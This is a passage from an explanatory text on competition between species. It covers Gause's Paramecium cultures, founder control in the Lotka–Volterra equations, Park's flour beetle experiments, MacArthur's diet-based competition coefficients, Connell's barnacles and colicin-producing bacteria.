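The new food was a single bacterial species, *Bacillus pyocyaneus*, grown separately on a solid jelly. Each day Gause scraped off a standard loopful and stirred it into ten cubic centimetres of a weak salt solution in which the bacteria could not multiply, so the *Paramecium* got the same ration daily. He started each mixed tube with 20 *P. aurelia* and 20 *P. caudatum* in five cubic centimetres, at 26°C. Every day he stirred the tube, took out a tenth of it, and counted and destroyed the animals in that tenth. He then spun the remaining animals to the bottom, drew off the old liquid and poured in fresh food. Every second day he also rinsed them in clean salt solution to remove waste products.

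The first series ran for 25 days, with three tubes of both species mixed, four of *P. caudatum* alone and three of *P. aurelia* alone. Both species persisted when grown alone. For a second series, Gause made the liquid more alkaline, buffered it with phosphate, and used two strengths of food, with two tubes of each kind. The table gives the average count of each species in half a cubic centimetre of the mixed cultures, with *P. aurelia* first.

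| Medium | Day 4 | Day 8 | Day 16 | Day 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbuffered | 58 and 29 | 221 and 124 | 363 and 55 | 350 and 20 |
| Buffered, full ration | 144 and 52 | 240 and 40 | 294 and 9 | – |
| Buffered, half ration | 141 and 24 | 162 and 21 | 220 and 0 | – |

The populations of *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* both grew at first. Once they were using all the food, *P. aurelia* kept increasing and *P. caudatum* declined. Both species also outcompeted *Stylonychia pustulata*, which Gause paired with each *Paramecium* in three further tubes.

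Macmillan's textbook figure *Competition for a limiting resource* presents the *Paramecium* result as a demonstration that two species competing for the same limiting resource cannot coexist. That is a broad conclusion to draw from seven mixed tubes and one pair of species. Only the half-ration cultures reached a count of zero. After 25 days in the unbuffered medium, a tube still held about 200 *P. caudatum*, ten times as many as Gause had put in. The trend was clear and the same in all three media, so extinction is a fair extrapolation for the other cultures, but it was not observed in them. Gause himself wrote that one species had always displaced the other entirely, so the overstatement did not originate in the textbooks. He was more careful in his preface, where he warned that the results often did not agree with the relatively simple theory.

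The equations do not neatly explain the victory either. On the half ration, *P. aurelia* alone reached a volume of 105 and *P. caudatum* alone reached 64. Gause reasoned that if the same ration supports both volumes, a unit of *P. caudatum* must eat 105/64, or 1.64, times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*. He used 1.64 and its inverse, 0.61, as the competition coefficients. But coefficients calculated this way make the two zero-growth lines coincide whatever the capacities are, so any mixture that uses up the food should persist.

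(Even these coefficients held for only part of the experiment. In the first days *P. caudatum* grew better in company than alone, and Gause had to give the effect of *P. aurelia* on it a negative sign. He thought the bacteria were initially too dense for *P. caudatum*, so that a second species eating them was a help.)

Gause attributed the outcome to his daily sampling. Removing a tenth of the animals opened up places, and the faster-growing species took more than its share of them. *P. aurelia* had an r of 1.12 per day, against 0.79 for *P. caudatum*. *P. aurelia* could replace its losses until the populations were using about 91% of the food supply, while *P. caudatum* could do so only up to about 87%. This is Volterra's argument again, and r helped decide the winner because the deaths came from sampling, which the competition equations don't include.

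The mechanism is sound, but it seems too weak to explain how quickly *P. caudatum* disappeared. With these constants, *P. caudatum* should have declined by about 3% a day once *P. aurelia* filled the tube, halving roughly every three weeks. In the half-ration tubes, its sample count fell from 24 to zero in 12 days. Even if it had stopped dividing, twelve removals of a tenth would have left about seven animals in the sample. These estimates are rough, because the counts are small and Gause estimated the constants from cultures that he was also thinning, but something else was probably harming *P. caudatum*. Gause admitted that he could not yet explain the speed of its decline.

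### Waste products and the choice of winner

The likely cause is the food. Gause had meant to reduce competition for food to its simplest form, but the bacterium he chose, *Bacillus pyocyaneus*, was mildly poisonous to *P. caudatum*. He reports that its waste products inhibited that species, while *P. aurelia* resisted them.

The two species had different relative advantages without that bacterium. In *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth of a mixed population*, Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) grew them in liquid altered by earlier cultures. *P. caudatum* grew faster there, and *P. aurelia* tolerated waste products better. They concluded that *P. caudatum* should win when rapid use of food decides the competition, and *P. aurelia* when resistance to waste does. Gause had removed most of the *Paramecium* waste from his tubes by rinsing the animals every second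 day, but he had added fresh bacteria every day. His result that *P. aurelia* excludes *P. caudatum* therefore depends on the medium as well as the species.

Changing the medium can also alter the result of competition by affecting a species' rival. Gause's 1936 review, *The Principles of Biocoenology*, describes tubes containing nine species of protozoa. Without added phosphate, *Holosticha* kept *Paramecium bursaria* from developing fully. Phosphate depressed *Holosticha*, and *P. bursaria* took its place. Phosphate made almost no difference to *P. bursaria* grown alone, so testing that species by itself would not have revealed why it succeeded in the mixture.

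### Coexistence with *Paramecium bursaria*

In 1934 Gause believed that the equations, with the usual coefficients, did not allow two competing species to survive together, and that both would persist only if each occupied a niche where it had the advantage. He was already working on such a case, in which he fed *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria* a mixture of bacteria and yeast. He did not stir the mixture, so the bacteria stayed suspended in the upper liquid and the yeast sank. *P. aurelia* made better use of the bacteria, and *P. bursaria* of the yeast. Both could live anywhere in the tube, but competition pushed each toward the part where it fed best, and both persisted. In the model's terms, each species limited its own growth more than the other's.

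Gause names *P. aurelia* as the partner in his 1936 summary. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, another textbook figure, shows *P. caudatum* instead, so that the same species dies out beside one relative and survives beside another. It attributes the difference to diet, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of diet, because food type, feeding depth and the competing species all changed together.

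In *Did Gause Have a Yeast Infection?*, Pritchard, Porter and Montagnes (2016) cast doubt on Gause's predator–prey experiments, in which *Paramecium* ate yeast and the two populations appeared to cycle. They offered *P. aurelia* eight kinds of yeast and found that it swallowed them but could not grow on them. They argue that bacteria had undoubtedly contaminated Gause's cultures and were the real food. They add that he kept the cycles going by putting in more yeast and more *Paramecium*. Their criticism does not apply to his experiments on competition between two yeasts, which had no predator.

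The textbook account of the coexistence experiment, in which one species lived on bacteria and *P. bursaria* lived on yeast, requires that *P. bursaria* can grow on yeast. Pritchard and colleagues found that *P. caudatum* cannot, but they do not list *P. bursaria* among the species that are unable to do so. Gause reported that *P. bursaria* given only yeast multiplied from about 9 to between 60 and 90 per half cubic centimetre in five days, but unnoticed bacteria could have produced the same increase. If they did, the textbook account would be wrong, though the separation between the upper liquid and the bottom might still have allowed the two species to coexist.

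*P. bursaria* also gets sugars from green algae living inside its cell, a source of food that neither explanation mentions. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* reports a modern experiment that isolates the effect of these algae. The experimenters grew *P. bursaria*, with and without its algae, alongside a competitor for the same bacteria, either *Colpidium striatum* or *Tetrahymena pyriformis*. The competitors coexisted when *P. bursaria* had its algae, but one excluded the other when the algae had been removed. This shows that *P. bursaria* can coexist with a competitor for bacteria without yeast to eat, although the pairings differ from Gause's. The experimenters also found signs that substances released in *P. bursaria* cultures affected *Tetrahymena*. Gause had suspected something similar in 1935.

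Gause's mixture of *P. bursaria* and *P. aurelia* returned to the same proportions after some disturbances, as a stable equilibrium should. It did not return from other combinations of numbers, because *P. aurelia* was sensitive to the waste products that had built up, and the cultures settled at different mixtures depending on their starting numbers.

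## When starting numbers or chance decide the winner

Gause's last cultures settled at different mixtures depending on their starting numbers, but both species survived. In founder control, the starting numbers determine which species survives. This happens when α₁₂K₂ > K₁ and α₂₁K₁ > K₂, so neither species can increase when it is rare and the other is common. Bacteria that release toxins against other strains can meet this condition, as can beetles that eat each other's young.

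### An unstable balance

Suppose K₁ = 1,000, K₂ = 800, α₁₂ = 1.5 and α₂₁ = 1.0. A full population 2 crowds population 1 as much as 1,200 of population 1's own members would, which exceeds population 1's capacity of 1,000. A full population 1 crowds population 2 as much as 1,000 of population 2's own members would, which exceeds population 2's capacity of 800. If r is 0.1 a year for both, a few members of population 1 entering a full population 2 decline by 2% a year, and a few members of population 2 entering a full population 1 decline by 2.5% a year.

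The zero-growth lines cross where each population numbers 400. Crowding is then 400 + 600 = 1,000 for population 1 and 400 + 400 = 800 for population 2. These totals equal their carrying capacities, so neither population changes. Adding ten individuals to population 1 puts both slightly over capacity. Both shrink, but population 2 shrinks faster, and population 1 begins to recover as population 2 declines. At first, the gap between them grows by only about 1% a year and takes about 70 years to double.

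Fassoni and Braga (2019) prove in *Resilience Analysis for Competing Populations* that a single rising curve through the crossing separates the starting numbers that lead population 1 to win from those that lead population 2 to win. The set of starting points that lead to an outcome is called that outcome's basin of attraction. When the growth rates are equal, the boundary between the two basins is a straight line from the origin through the crossing. In this example the line is N₁ = N₂, so whichever population is larger at the start wins. Population 1 wins from 60% of the starting combinations in which neither population exceeds its carrying capacity.

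A basin can be very small. *Nucleation beyond Equilibrium* (2026), a study of how invaders spread through such systems, points out that a population can be stable against tiny disturbances and still lose to a modest one. If α₂₁ falls from 1.0 to 0.81, a full population 1 still repels a few invaders, because 810 is above population 2's capacity of 800. But the crossing moves to about 930 of population 1 and 47 of population 2, and with equal growth rates any group of more than 50 invaders takes over. The growth-when-rare test gives the same answer for both values of α₂₁, although population 1 is far easier to displace at 0.81.

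### Why growth rates matter here

The intrinsic growth rates do not move the crossing, but they bend the boundary that passes through it. Fassoni and Braga give an approximate formula for the curve, which for these capacities and coefficients becomes

N₂ = 400 × (N₁/400)^(r₂/r₁).

The formula is exact when the growth rates are equal. The table gives the boundary, calculated numerically from the equations, as the number of individuals that population 2 must exceed to win.

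| Starting size of population 1 | r₂ is half of r₁ | r₂ equals r₁ | r₂ is twice r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 193 | 100 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 655 | 1,000 | 2,180 |

Fast growth helps population 2 when both populations start small, because it can become large before crowding slows its growth. If population 1 is already at its carrying capacity, population 2 must arrive in numbers far above its own carrying capacity to win, and fast growth hurts it. Both populations are then over capacity, and because r multiplies the whole equation, a population with a high r also shrinks faster.

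Fassoni and Braga explain the disadvantage by saying that slower reproduction reduces competition within the species. They conclude that, in the limit where a native population reproduces extremely slowly compared with its invader, it cannot lose to any number of invaders if it starts above its level at the crossing. This holds for the equations, but slower reproduction may also lower K, as in the earlier disease example, and so make the native more vulnerable.

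Founder control also appears in models with seasons. *Bistable Dynamics and Complete Classifications of A Seasonal Competition Model* (2026) applies one to *Aedes aegypti* and *Aedes albopictus*, two mosquitoes that spread disease. Depending on the parameters, both species die out, one wins whatever the starting numbers, or the starting numbers decide which one wins.

### Head starts, luck and genes

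The equations always produce the same winner from the same starting numbers. A head start can therefore explain why cultures with different starting numbers have different winners, but not why identical cultures do.

Chance can decide the winner because real births and deaths happen one at a time, at unpredictable moments. *Fixation in the stochastic Lotka-Volterra model with small fitness trade-offs* (2018) replaces the smooth equations with random events: a birth, a natural death, a death from crowding within the species, or a death from competition with the other species. Ecologists call this randomness demographic stochasticity, and it matters most in small populations.

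If population 1 starts with eight individuals and population 2 with twelve, and both have the same growth rate, population 2 always wins in the equations above. But if individuals reproduce at random times, and we ignore deaths and early crowding, population 1 pulls ahead in about 18% of cases. With 80 and 120 individuals, which keeps the same proportions, population 1 pulls ahead in only about 0.2% of cases, because random differences average out in larger groups. Chance can still decide the winner between large populations if they start close enough to the boundary between the two outcomes.

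The founders may also differ genetically. If an experimenter takes four beetles for each vial from a varied stock, one vial may receive unusually good competitors and the next unusually poor ones. The outcome may then look random even if the founders' genes had already determined it. Geneticists call the result of such sampling a founder effect. Despite the similar name, it is different from founder control, which concerns the number of founders rather than their genes.

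Differing winners do not prove founder control either. *Determinism vs. stochasticity in competitive flour beetle communities* (2024) notes that chance can also eliminate the superior competitor, an outcome ecologists call competitive indeterminacy. This can happen even to a species that would always win if both populations were large. The paper also says that randomness in ecology usually reflects missing knowledge about the causes of population growth. Whether an outcome is attributed to chance or to genes therefore depends partly on what the experimenter measured.

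### Park's flour beetles

The American ecologist Thomas Park studied competition between two flour beetles, *Tribolium castaneum* and *Tribolium confusum*, for about twenty years. He chose close relatives because Darwin had argued that the struggle is generally most severe between species of the same genus. The beetles were also convenient because flour is both their food and their habitat.

In his 1948 study, Park kept mixed cultures with and without *Adelina*, a single-celled parasite of the beetles. *T. castaneum* usually won in the uninfected cultures, while *T. confusum* usually won in the infected ones, because the parasite did more harm to *T. castaneum*. Both species competed in the same flour with or without the parasite, so knowing that they shared a resource was not enough to predict the winner. *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology*, a review of research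 on these insects, lists parasites among a wide range of external factors that affect competition between them.

For the 1954 study, Park combined three temperatures with two levels of humidity. Griesemer (1988) describes the procedure in *Causal Explanation in Laboratory Ecology*. Park put pairs of beetles into vials of flour and yeast, at one beetle per gram. Every 30 days he sifted the flour through cloths of different mesh, counted the beetles by sex and life stage, and returned them to fresh flour. He continued for up to five years, until one species in each mixed culture had died out. He also kept each species alone in every climate. The results below come from a 1956 summary by Park and the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott.

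| Temperature and humidity | Average density alone, *castaneum* / *confusum* | Cultures won by *castaneum* | Cultures won by *confusum* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34°C, 70% | 38 / 41 | 100% | 0% |
| 34°C, 30% | 10 / 24 | 10% | 90% |
| 29°C, 70% | 50 / 33 | 86% | 14% |
| 29°C, 30% | 19 / 30 | 13% | 87% |
| 24°C, 70% | 45 / 28 | 29% | 71% |
| 24°C, 30% | 3 / 26 | 0% | 100% |

*T. confusum* won most mixed cultures in dry flour, and *T. castaneum* won most in moist flour at the two higher temperatures. In the cool, moist climate, *T. castaneum* lost 71% of the mixed cultures, even though it reached a much higher density than *T. confusum* when each was grown alone. As in the equations, a larger carrying capacity did not guarantee victory.

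Every mixed culture lost one of its two species. In five of the climates, both species persisted when grown alone, so the loss of one in the mixed cultures is good evidence of competition. In the cool, dry climate, *T. castaneum* could not persist even alone, so its loss in every mixed culture there is weak evidence of competition.

In the four climates with percentages between 0 and 100, cultures with the same starting numbers, food and climate had different winners. Neyman, Park and Scott called this "empirical indeterminism" and proposed treating each species' survival as an event whose probability depended on the conditions and could sometimes be zero or one. This described the results well but did not explain what caused the different winners.

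### Competition by cannibalism

The beetles compete mainly by eating the young of both species. Larvae and adults eat eggs, and adults also eat pupae, the motionless stage between larva and adult. Edmunds, Cushing and colleagues (2003) report in *Park's Tribolium competition experiments* that researchers did not fully recognise cannibalism as the main form of competition in these cultures until 1970. The beetles also release chemicals into the flour. Bullock, Legault and Melbourne (2020) found in *Interspecific Chemical Competition Between Tribolium castaneum and Tribolium confusum* that these chemicals make the other species lay fewer eggs and develop faster.

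Cannibalism can produce founder control because losses among the young depend on how many adults and larvae there are to eat them. A few females may lay plenty of eggs, but they can't replace themselves if a large rival population eats nearly all the eggs. The same species might win if it started with higher numbers, because it could then eat enough of its rival's eggs and pupae to keep that population down.

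This requires each species to suppress the other more than itself, which may not hold for every strain or set-up. In *Initial abundance and stochasticity influence competitive outcome in communities*, Dallas, Melbourne and colleagues (2021) estimated these effects from an experiment where adults stayed with the eggs for only 24 hours. In their best-fitting model, 100 *T. castaneum* adults would reduce the survival of their own species' young to about 33% of what it would otherwise be, and that of *T. confusum* young to about 55%. If the two species had similar growth rates, *T. confusum* could invade a full population of *T. castaneum*. But the adults had no chance to eat pupae, whereas adults in Park's cultures could do so continually.

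### Why did identical cultures have different winners?

Neyman, Park and Scott looked for an explanation in chance births and deaths. Mathematicians added random events to the competition equations and found that near an unstable balance, small early differences can decide the winner. In the early 1960s, the geneticist Michael Lerner and his colleagues, including Everett Dempster, proposed a founder effect. They argued that Park's small groups of founders did not all represent the genetic variety of the original stock, and that the species with the better sample won in each vial.

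A later experiment kept the starting number of beetles fixed but varied the number of their ancestors, and so the amount of genetic sampling. *A Further Assessment of the Role of Founder Effects* (1970) reports 70 cultures, each started with ten pairs of each species that were the offspring of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 pairs. Over the first eight monthly counts, cultures with fewer ancestral pairs differed more from one another. In these cultures, *T. confusum* also died out more slowly, possibly because inbreeding weakened *T. castaneum* more.

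This is strong evidence that the founders' genes affect competition. It does not show that they caused most of Park's differing outcomes, because the experiment measured variation in beetle numbers during the first eight months. Park and Monte Lloyd had found evidence against such a large role for genes. The *Tribolium* review reports that populations that had won earlier contests were no more likely than others to win later ones. If they had won because of better genes, their descendants should have had an advantage, unless it depended on gene combinations that broke up in later generations.

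Patrick Leslie, Park and David Mertz tested the effect of starting numbers in 1968. They kept 25 mixed cultures at 29°C and 70% humidity, one for each combination of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 adults of each species. In 24 of them, one species died out, and the winner was the one their model predicted from the starting numbers. Their model, like the Lotka–Volterra equations, allows founder control, and the values they estimated put the beetles in that category. The experiment provided good evidence for the effect of a head start, but with only one culture per combination, it provided very little about why identical cultures differ.

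Mertz, Cawthon and Park (1976) returned to that question in *An experimental analysis of competitive indeterminacy in Tribolium*. The genetic and demographic explanations predict uncertain outcomes at different starting numbers. A large random sample of founders should carry nearly the same genes as the stock, so genetic sampling should matter little in large groups. Chance births and deaths can still decide the outcome in large groups that start near the boundary between the two basins. Griesemer reports that the winner varied among both small and large founding groups, which supported the demographic explanation. Later work found that inbreeding can still make *T. castaneum* a weaker competitor when the founding group is small, so genes probably contributed to some of the earlier results without being their main cause.

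Griesemer, a philosopher of biology, was mainly interested in what the dispute meant for Park's claim to have demonstrated competition. Park had assumed that similar species cannot coexist, and he used the elimination of one as his criterion for competition. If he had also been sampling genes without realising it, there was a second possible cause of the outcome that he had not controlled. This seriously weakens Park's explanation of which species won, but it does less damage to the conclusion that competition occurred. Both species did well alone in most climates, and one disappeared whenever they lived together. Even on the genetic account, the founders' genes decided the outcome by making one species a better competitor.

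Lineages with the same history can also drift apart genetically. *The Effect of Coexistence on Competitive Outcome* describes an experiment with ten mixed communities and ten pairs of populations that had previously lived apart, each tested in 15 replicate cultures. The lineages diverged even within the same treatment. Replicating each lineage separately shows whether winners vary within a lineage or only between lineages, which Park's overall percentages could not show.

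### The culture that kept both species

The exception among the 25 cultures of 1968 began with four *T. castaneum* and 32 *T. confusum*. By day 270 it had fewer than ten *T. castaneum* adults and more than 100 *T. confusum*. *T. castaneum* seemed certain to die out, as it did by day 510 in two similar cultures. Instead it stayed between 10 and 21 adults from day 330 to day 660, while *T. confusum* fell from 120 to 55. Both species then increased at about the same time and peaked around days 720 and 870. Both were still present when the experiment ended on day 960, more than 30 generations after it began.

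Leslie, Park and Mertz could not explain this satisfactorily and concluded that they had not observed coexistence, but Edmunds and colleagues proposed that they had. The 1968 model counted only adults, but cannibalism depends on life stages, so Edmunds and colleagues built a model that tracks the larvae, pupae and adults of both species in two-week steps. They then gradually increased the rate at which larvae ate the other species' eggs.

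At low rates both species coexisted, and at somewhat higher rates *T. castaneum* always won. In a narrow range above that, the starting numbers led either to coexistence or to victory for *T. castaneum*, and the next range showed ordinary founder control. At still higher rates, either species could still exclude the other, but from roughly equal starting numbers both could also persist in a cycle that repeated every two steps. Ordinary Lotka–Volterra competition between two populations cannot produce this combination of outcomes.

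The cycle works because the life stages of the two species rise and fall together. When there are many cannibalistic larvae and adults, there are few eggs and pupae for them to eat, and vice versa. This synchrony requires strong cannibalism, but it then reduces how much cannibalism occurs. More intense competition can therefore allow the species to coexist, contrary to the standard equations.

Edmunds and colleagues suggest that cannibalism between the species increased slightly in the exceptional culture, moving it from founder control into the range where the model predicts a cycle. Their simulations closely resemble the beetle counts, but they used plausible parameter values, mostly from experiments on *T. castaneum* alone, and did not fit the model to those counts. The predicted cycle repeats every four weeks, and Park's team counted the adults every 30 days, so successive counts would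 have fallen at nearly the same phase of the cycle. The counts would have drifted through all its phases in about 420 days, making a rapid alternation look like a slow rise and fall.

The coexistence may instead have been temporary, which the model also produces for long periods when its values are near those that permit the cycle. Rael, Vincent and Cushing (2011) proposed that evolution during the experiment could have changed the outcome, although Park's team had checked the beetles for a change and found none. One exceptional culture is not enough to decide between these explanations. To test for a lasting cycle, an experimenter would need to set up several cultures with the same starting numbers and count every life stage at least every two weeks. Desharnais, Edmunds and colleagues later added random disturbances to the model. These could drive a species extinct, so a cycle that persists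 in the model without them might not last in a small vial.

### Chance and arrival order in later experiments

Dallas and colleagues extended the range of starting numbers to 256 beetles per species and used 768 populations, with eight or fifteen copies of each combination. They let the adults lay eggs for a day, removed the adults, and counted the offspring five weeks later. They compared eight models with different combinations of chance births and deaths, differences between individual beetles, variation in the environment, and random variation in the number of females.

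A model with only chance births and deaths fitted the results poorly. The best basic model for the mixed populations included all four kinds of randomness. But when the researchers allowed the two species to have different amounts of environmental and individual variation, the best version no longer included differences between individuals. The kinds of randomness are therefore hard to tell apart even with hundreds of populations, and Park had far fewer. In simulations of up to 1,000 generations, the kinds of randomness in the model affected how long the species lived together and how predictable the winner was. These simulations extrapolate from a single generation of real beetles.

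Population size has a similar effect on competition between single-celled organisms. *Population size affects competitive outcomes in a model protist system* (Legault, Fox and Melbourne, 2014) attributes this effect to random drift in the organisms' numbers.

A priority effect occurs when the order in which species arrive changes the outcome. Founder control can produce one because the first species has time to multiply before the second arrives. Suppose ten members of population 1 enter an empty site ten years before ten members of population 2, with the capacities and coefficients used above. If r₁ is 0.1, population 1 has about 27 members when population 2 arrives. Population 2 loses if it has the same growth rate, but wins if its growth rate is twice as high, because it then needs only about two individuals to win.

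Besides having greater numbers, a beetle species that arrives first may have larvae old enough to eat the newcomers' eggs, and it may have used up food or released chemicals into the flour. *Priority determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment* tested arrival order in the same two species and concluded that timing and available food can matter as well as which species is competing. An early lead in such an experiment could still disappear later, so to establish founder control, an experimenter would have to let each species reach its carrying capacity alone, add a few individuals of the other, and show that the newcomers decline in both cases.

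## Resource use, direct harm and unequal competitors

A competition coefficient measures how much a competitor reduces a species' growth, whatever the mechanism. An α₂₁ of 0.9 for two bird species could reflect exploitative competition, in which they eat many of the same seeds, possibly without ever meeting, or interference competition, in which one chases the other off the feeding ground. The difference matters because eating the same food rarely leads to founder control, whereas direct harm easily can.

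### From diets to coefficients

Around 1970, the American ecologist Robert MacArthur worked out how competition coefficients follow from what species eat. *Stability and feasibility of Microbial Consumer-Resource Model* (2026) explains that he assumed food stocks change much faster than the populations that eat them. The stocks are then always at the level that current population sizes allow, so population sizes can replace food stocks in the growth equations, which gives the equations the Lotka–Volterra form.

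*Dynamical persistence in resource-consumer models* (2020) uses the simplest version of his model. Suppose two species of bird eat seeds and insects, and there are 100 units of each food when no birds are present. Each bird of species 1 lowers the stock of seeds by 0.03 units and the stock of insects by 0.01. It also gains 0.03 in yearly growth for every unit of seeds in stock, and 0.01 for every unit of insects. The effects are reversed for species 2, at 0.01 for seeds and 0.03 for insects. Growth per bird is the total gain minus a fixed amount needed to stay alive, which is 3.0 for species 1 and 3.2 for species 2.

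The first bird of species 1 gains 3 from seeds and 1 from insects and needs 3 to maintain itself, so r₁ is 4 − 3 = 1. With 1,000 of these birds, the seed stock is down to 70 and the insect stock to 90, and each bird gains 2.1 + 0.9 = 3.0. That is just enough to maintain itself, so K₁ is 1,000. The same calculation gives species 2 an r of 0.8 and a K of 800.

One more bird of species 2 lowers seeds by 0.01 and insects by 0.03, which costs each bird of species 1

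0.03 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0006

in growth. One more bird of species 1 costs it 0.03² + 0.01² = 0.001. The competition coefficient α₁₂ is the ratio of the two, 0.6, and α₂₁ is also 0.6 because the diets mirror each other. Both species can grow when rare, and they settle at about 813 and 313 birds.

To see what diets can do in general, write s₁ and t₁ for species 1's use of seeds and insects, and s₂ and t₂ for species 2's. Then

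α₁₂ = (s₁s₂ + t₁t₂)/(s₁² + t₁²),
α₂₁ = (s₁s₂ + t₁t₂)/(s₂² + t₂²),

and some algebra gives

1 − α₁₂α₂₁ = (s₁t₂ − s₂t₁)² / [(s₁² + t₁²)(s₂² + t₂²)].

The right-hand side is a square divided by a positive number, so it is never negative and α₁₂α₂₁ is never above 1. The product equals 1 only when both species eat the two foods in the same proportions, which is Volterra's case. Founder control requires a product above 1, so it cannot happen in this model. The same limit holds for any number of foods.

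The fuller formula in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) can give foods different weights. A food counts for more if it is rich in energy or abundant when nothing eats it, and for less if it renews quickly. The limit still holds with these weights as long as a unit of seeds is worth the same number of insects to both species.

The limit can fail if a species destroys food that it does not depend on. The lectures describe the strength of competition as the overlap between what one species requires and what the other depletes. In the bird example, each species mostly depletes the food it needs most. Suppose instead that species 1 still lives mainly on seeds but scares off so many insects that each bird lowers the stock of insects by 0.03 and of seeds by 0.01, while species 2 lives mainly on insects but lowers seeds by 0.03 and insects by 0.01. Each species now mostly depletes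 the other's main food, so both coefficients rise to 1.67. Their product is 2.8, and the winner depends on the starting numbers.

MacArthur's formula also assumes that no food runs out. If 4,000 birds of species 1 arrived at once, the formula would put the stock of seeds at minus 20 units. The real stock would stop at zero, and further birds would take no more seeds from species 2. *Direct competition results from strong competiton for limited resource* (2012) points out that whether a food runs out depends on the starting numbers and can change as the populations do. In that case, no single pair of coefficients describes the competition throughout.

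If diets determine the coefficients, species that live in similar ways should compete more. Mahon, Jennings and colleagues (2021), in *Functional similarity, not phylogenetic relatedness, predicts the relative strength of competition*, found that similarity in functional traits predicted the relative strength of competition, while evolutionary relatedness did not. This fits MacArthur's argument better than Darwin's view that close relatives compete most severely, which guided Park's choice of beetles.

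### Adding direct harm

*Awakened oscillations in coupled consumer-resource pairs* (2014) notes that MacArthur's derivation does not explain interference in terms of competition for food. Any direct harm adds to the effect of lost food. Suppose birds of each species also attack the other, and each attacker reduces the other species' growth by a further 0.0008 per bird. The total reduction rises from 0.0006 to 0.0014, both coefficients rise to 1.4, and their product is 1.96. A full population 1 crowds population 2 as much as 1,400 of population 2's own members would, and a full population 2 crowds population 1 as much as 1,120 of population 1's own members would. Neither population can grow when rare, although their diets are as different as before.

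Aggression does not have this effect if the birds attack their own species just as often. Adding 0.0008 to the within-species effects as well reduces the carrying capacities to about 556 and 444 and raises the coefficients only to 0.78. The two species still coexist, though population 2 barely persists. Direct harm can push the product above 1 only if it falls more heavily on the other species than on the attacker's own.

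### Connell's barnacles

Joseph Connell, an American ecologist, studied competition for space on the Isle of Cumbrae in Scotland in 1954 and 1955. Adults of the barnacle *Chthamalus stellatus* live in a band high on the shore there, while *Balanus balanoides* occupies almost everything below. Young *Chthamalus* also settle lower down, but few survive.

To find out why they died, Connell placed glass plates over patches of rock and marked the position of every *Chthamalus*, according to Knowt's *The Influence of Interspecific Competition and Other Factors on the Distribution*, a set of study notes on his 1961 paper. He also moved stones carrying *Chthamalus* to lower levels and screwed them to the rock. New *Balanus* settled that spring, reaching 49 per square centimetre. Connell then divided each mapped patch in two and, on the part chosen by a coin toss, used a needle to remove every *Balanus*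 that touched or closely surrounded a *Chthamalus*. He counted the survivors every four to six weeks for a year. Wire cages over some patches kept out most dog whelks, snails that eat barnacles.

*Chthamalus* survived better without *Balanus* in 14 of 16 areas. One exception was high on the shore, where adults of the two species normally mix, and the other was a stone where a starfish ate the barnacles. Connell later wrote that *Balanus* eliminated *Chthamalus* by growing faster and smothering, crushing or undercutting it. Two months into the experiment, *Balanus* had wholly or partly covered about 20% of the *Chthamalus* on the undisturbed parts and undercut another 4%.

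*Chthamalus* rarely killed its own kind. Of 167 that died on the cleared parts of six areas, only six died from crowding by other *Chthamalus*. Such deaths would be rare there anyway because *Chthamalus* was sparse, but they were also rare on a stone where it had settled at 32 per square centimetre. Of the 41 that died on that stone, *Balanus* lifted or crushed 33, and crowding by other *Chthamalus* killed only two.

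The timing of the deaths also suggests that *Balanus* was a cause. From October to mid-May, one group of young *Chthamalus* died at almost the same rate with and without *Balanus*. Over the next month, as *Balanus* grew, about 1.5% a day died beside it, compared with 0.2% where Connell had removed it. Dog whelks contributed too, since the cages greatly improved survival lower on the shore for the first eight months.

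*Balanus* tolerates heat and drying less well than *Chthamalus*, so it does not take over the top of the shore. During a spring with warm, calm weather, the highest area lost 92% of its one-year-old *Balanus* and 62% of its seven-month-old *Chthamalus*.

The experiment is strong evidence that *Balanus* keeps *Chthamalus* out of the lower shore. But Connell removed only *Balanus*, so he did not measure how much *Chthamalus* slows *Balanus*, and the experiment does not supply both competition coefficients. *Chthamalus* larvae also drift in from the plankton, so a patch can receive new barnacles every autumn even if none of its adults reproduce. The Lotka–Volterra equations assume instead that all new individuals come from the population already present.

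### Toxic bacteria

Some *Escherichia coli* release colicins, toxins that kill sensitive strains of the same species. Chao and Levin (1981), in *Structured habitats and the evolution of anticompetitor toxins in bacteria*, tested colicin producers against sensitive bacteria in liquid and in soft agar, a jelly that holds the cells in place. In liquid, the producers had the advantage only when they made up more than about 2% of the bacteria. In agar, they could spread even when they started out rare.

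The producers grow more slowly than the sensitive cells, so they need the toxin to make up the difference. In liquid, the toxin from a few producers spreads through the whole culture and is too dilute to kill many sensitive cells, and both strains can use any food left by the dead cells. Producers therefore lose when they start out rare but win when they are common enough for their toxin to kill the sensitive cells, an outcome called founder control.

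The threshold can be low if the toxin is powerful relative to how much making it slows the producers' growth. Suppose that producers grow 5% more slowly than sensitive cells, and that the toxin kills sensitive cells at a rate proportional to the producers' share of the population. If the two effects balance when that share is 2%, then in a culture made up almost entirely of producers, the toxin would kill sensitive cells two and a half times as fast as they could multiply.

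In agar, each cell grows into a colony of its own descendants. Chao and Levin explain that a producer colony kills the sensitive bacteria around it, which leaves an empty zone with more food for the colony. Even when producers are rare in the dish as a whole, they are common at the edge of their own colony. The competition equations don't include this local effect because they are based on the assumption that every individual meets every other equally often.

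The 2% threshold can vary with the strains and conditions. Ghazaryan, Giladi and Gillor (2019), in *The Effects of Colicin Production Rates on Allelopathic Interactions*, list bacterial density, available nutrients, starting frequencies and habitat structure among the factors that determine which strain wins. *The Weak Shall Inherit* reports that a producer of colicin A beat an otherwise identical strain without colicin at every starting frequency tested, even without spatial structure. Either making the toxin burdened the producer so little that it was beneficial at any frequency, or the producer's threshold was below the lowest frequency tested.

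Spatial structure can also protect sensitive bacteria. *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* explains that if toxin acts only where two strains meet, sensitive cells inside a large patch may be safe, whereas mixing would expose them all. So although structure helps a rare toxin producer get started, it may make eliminating the rival strain harder.

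### When one side does all the harm

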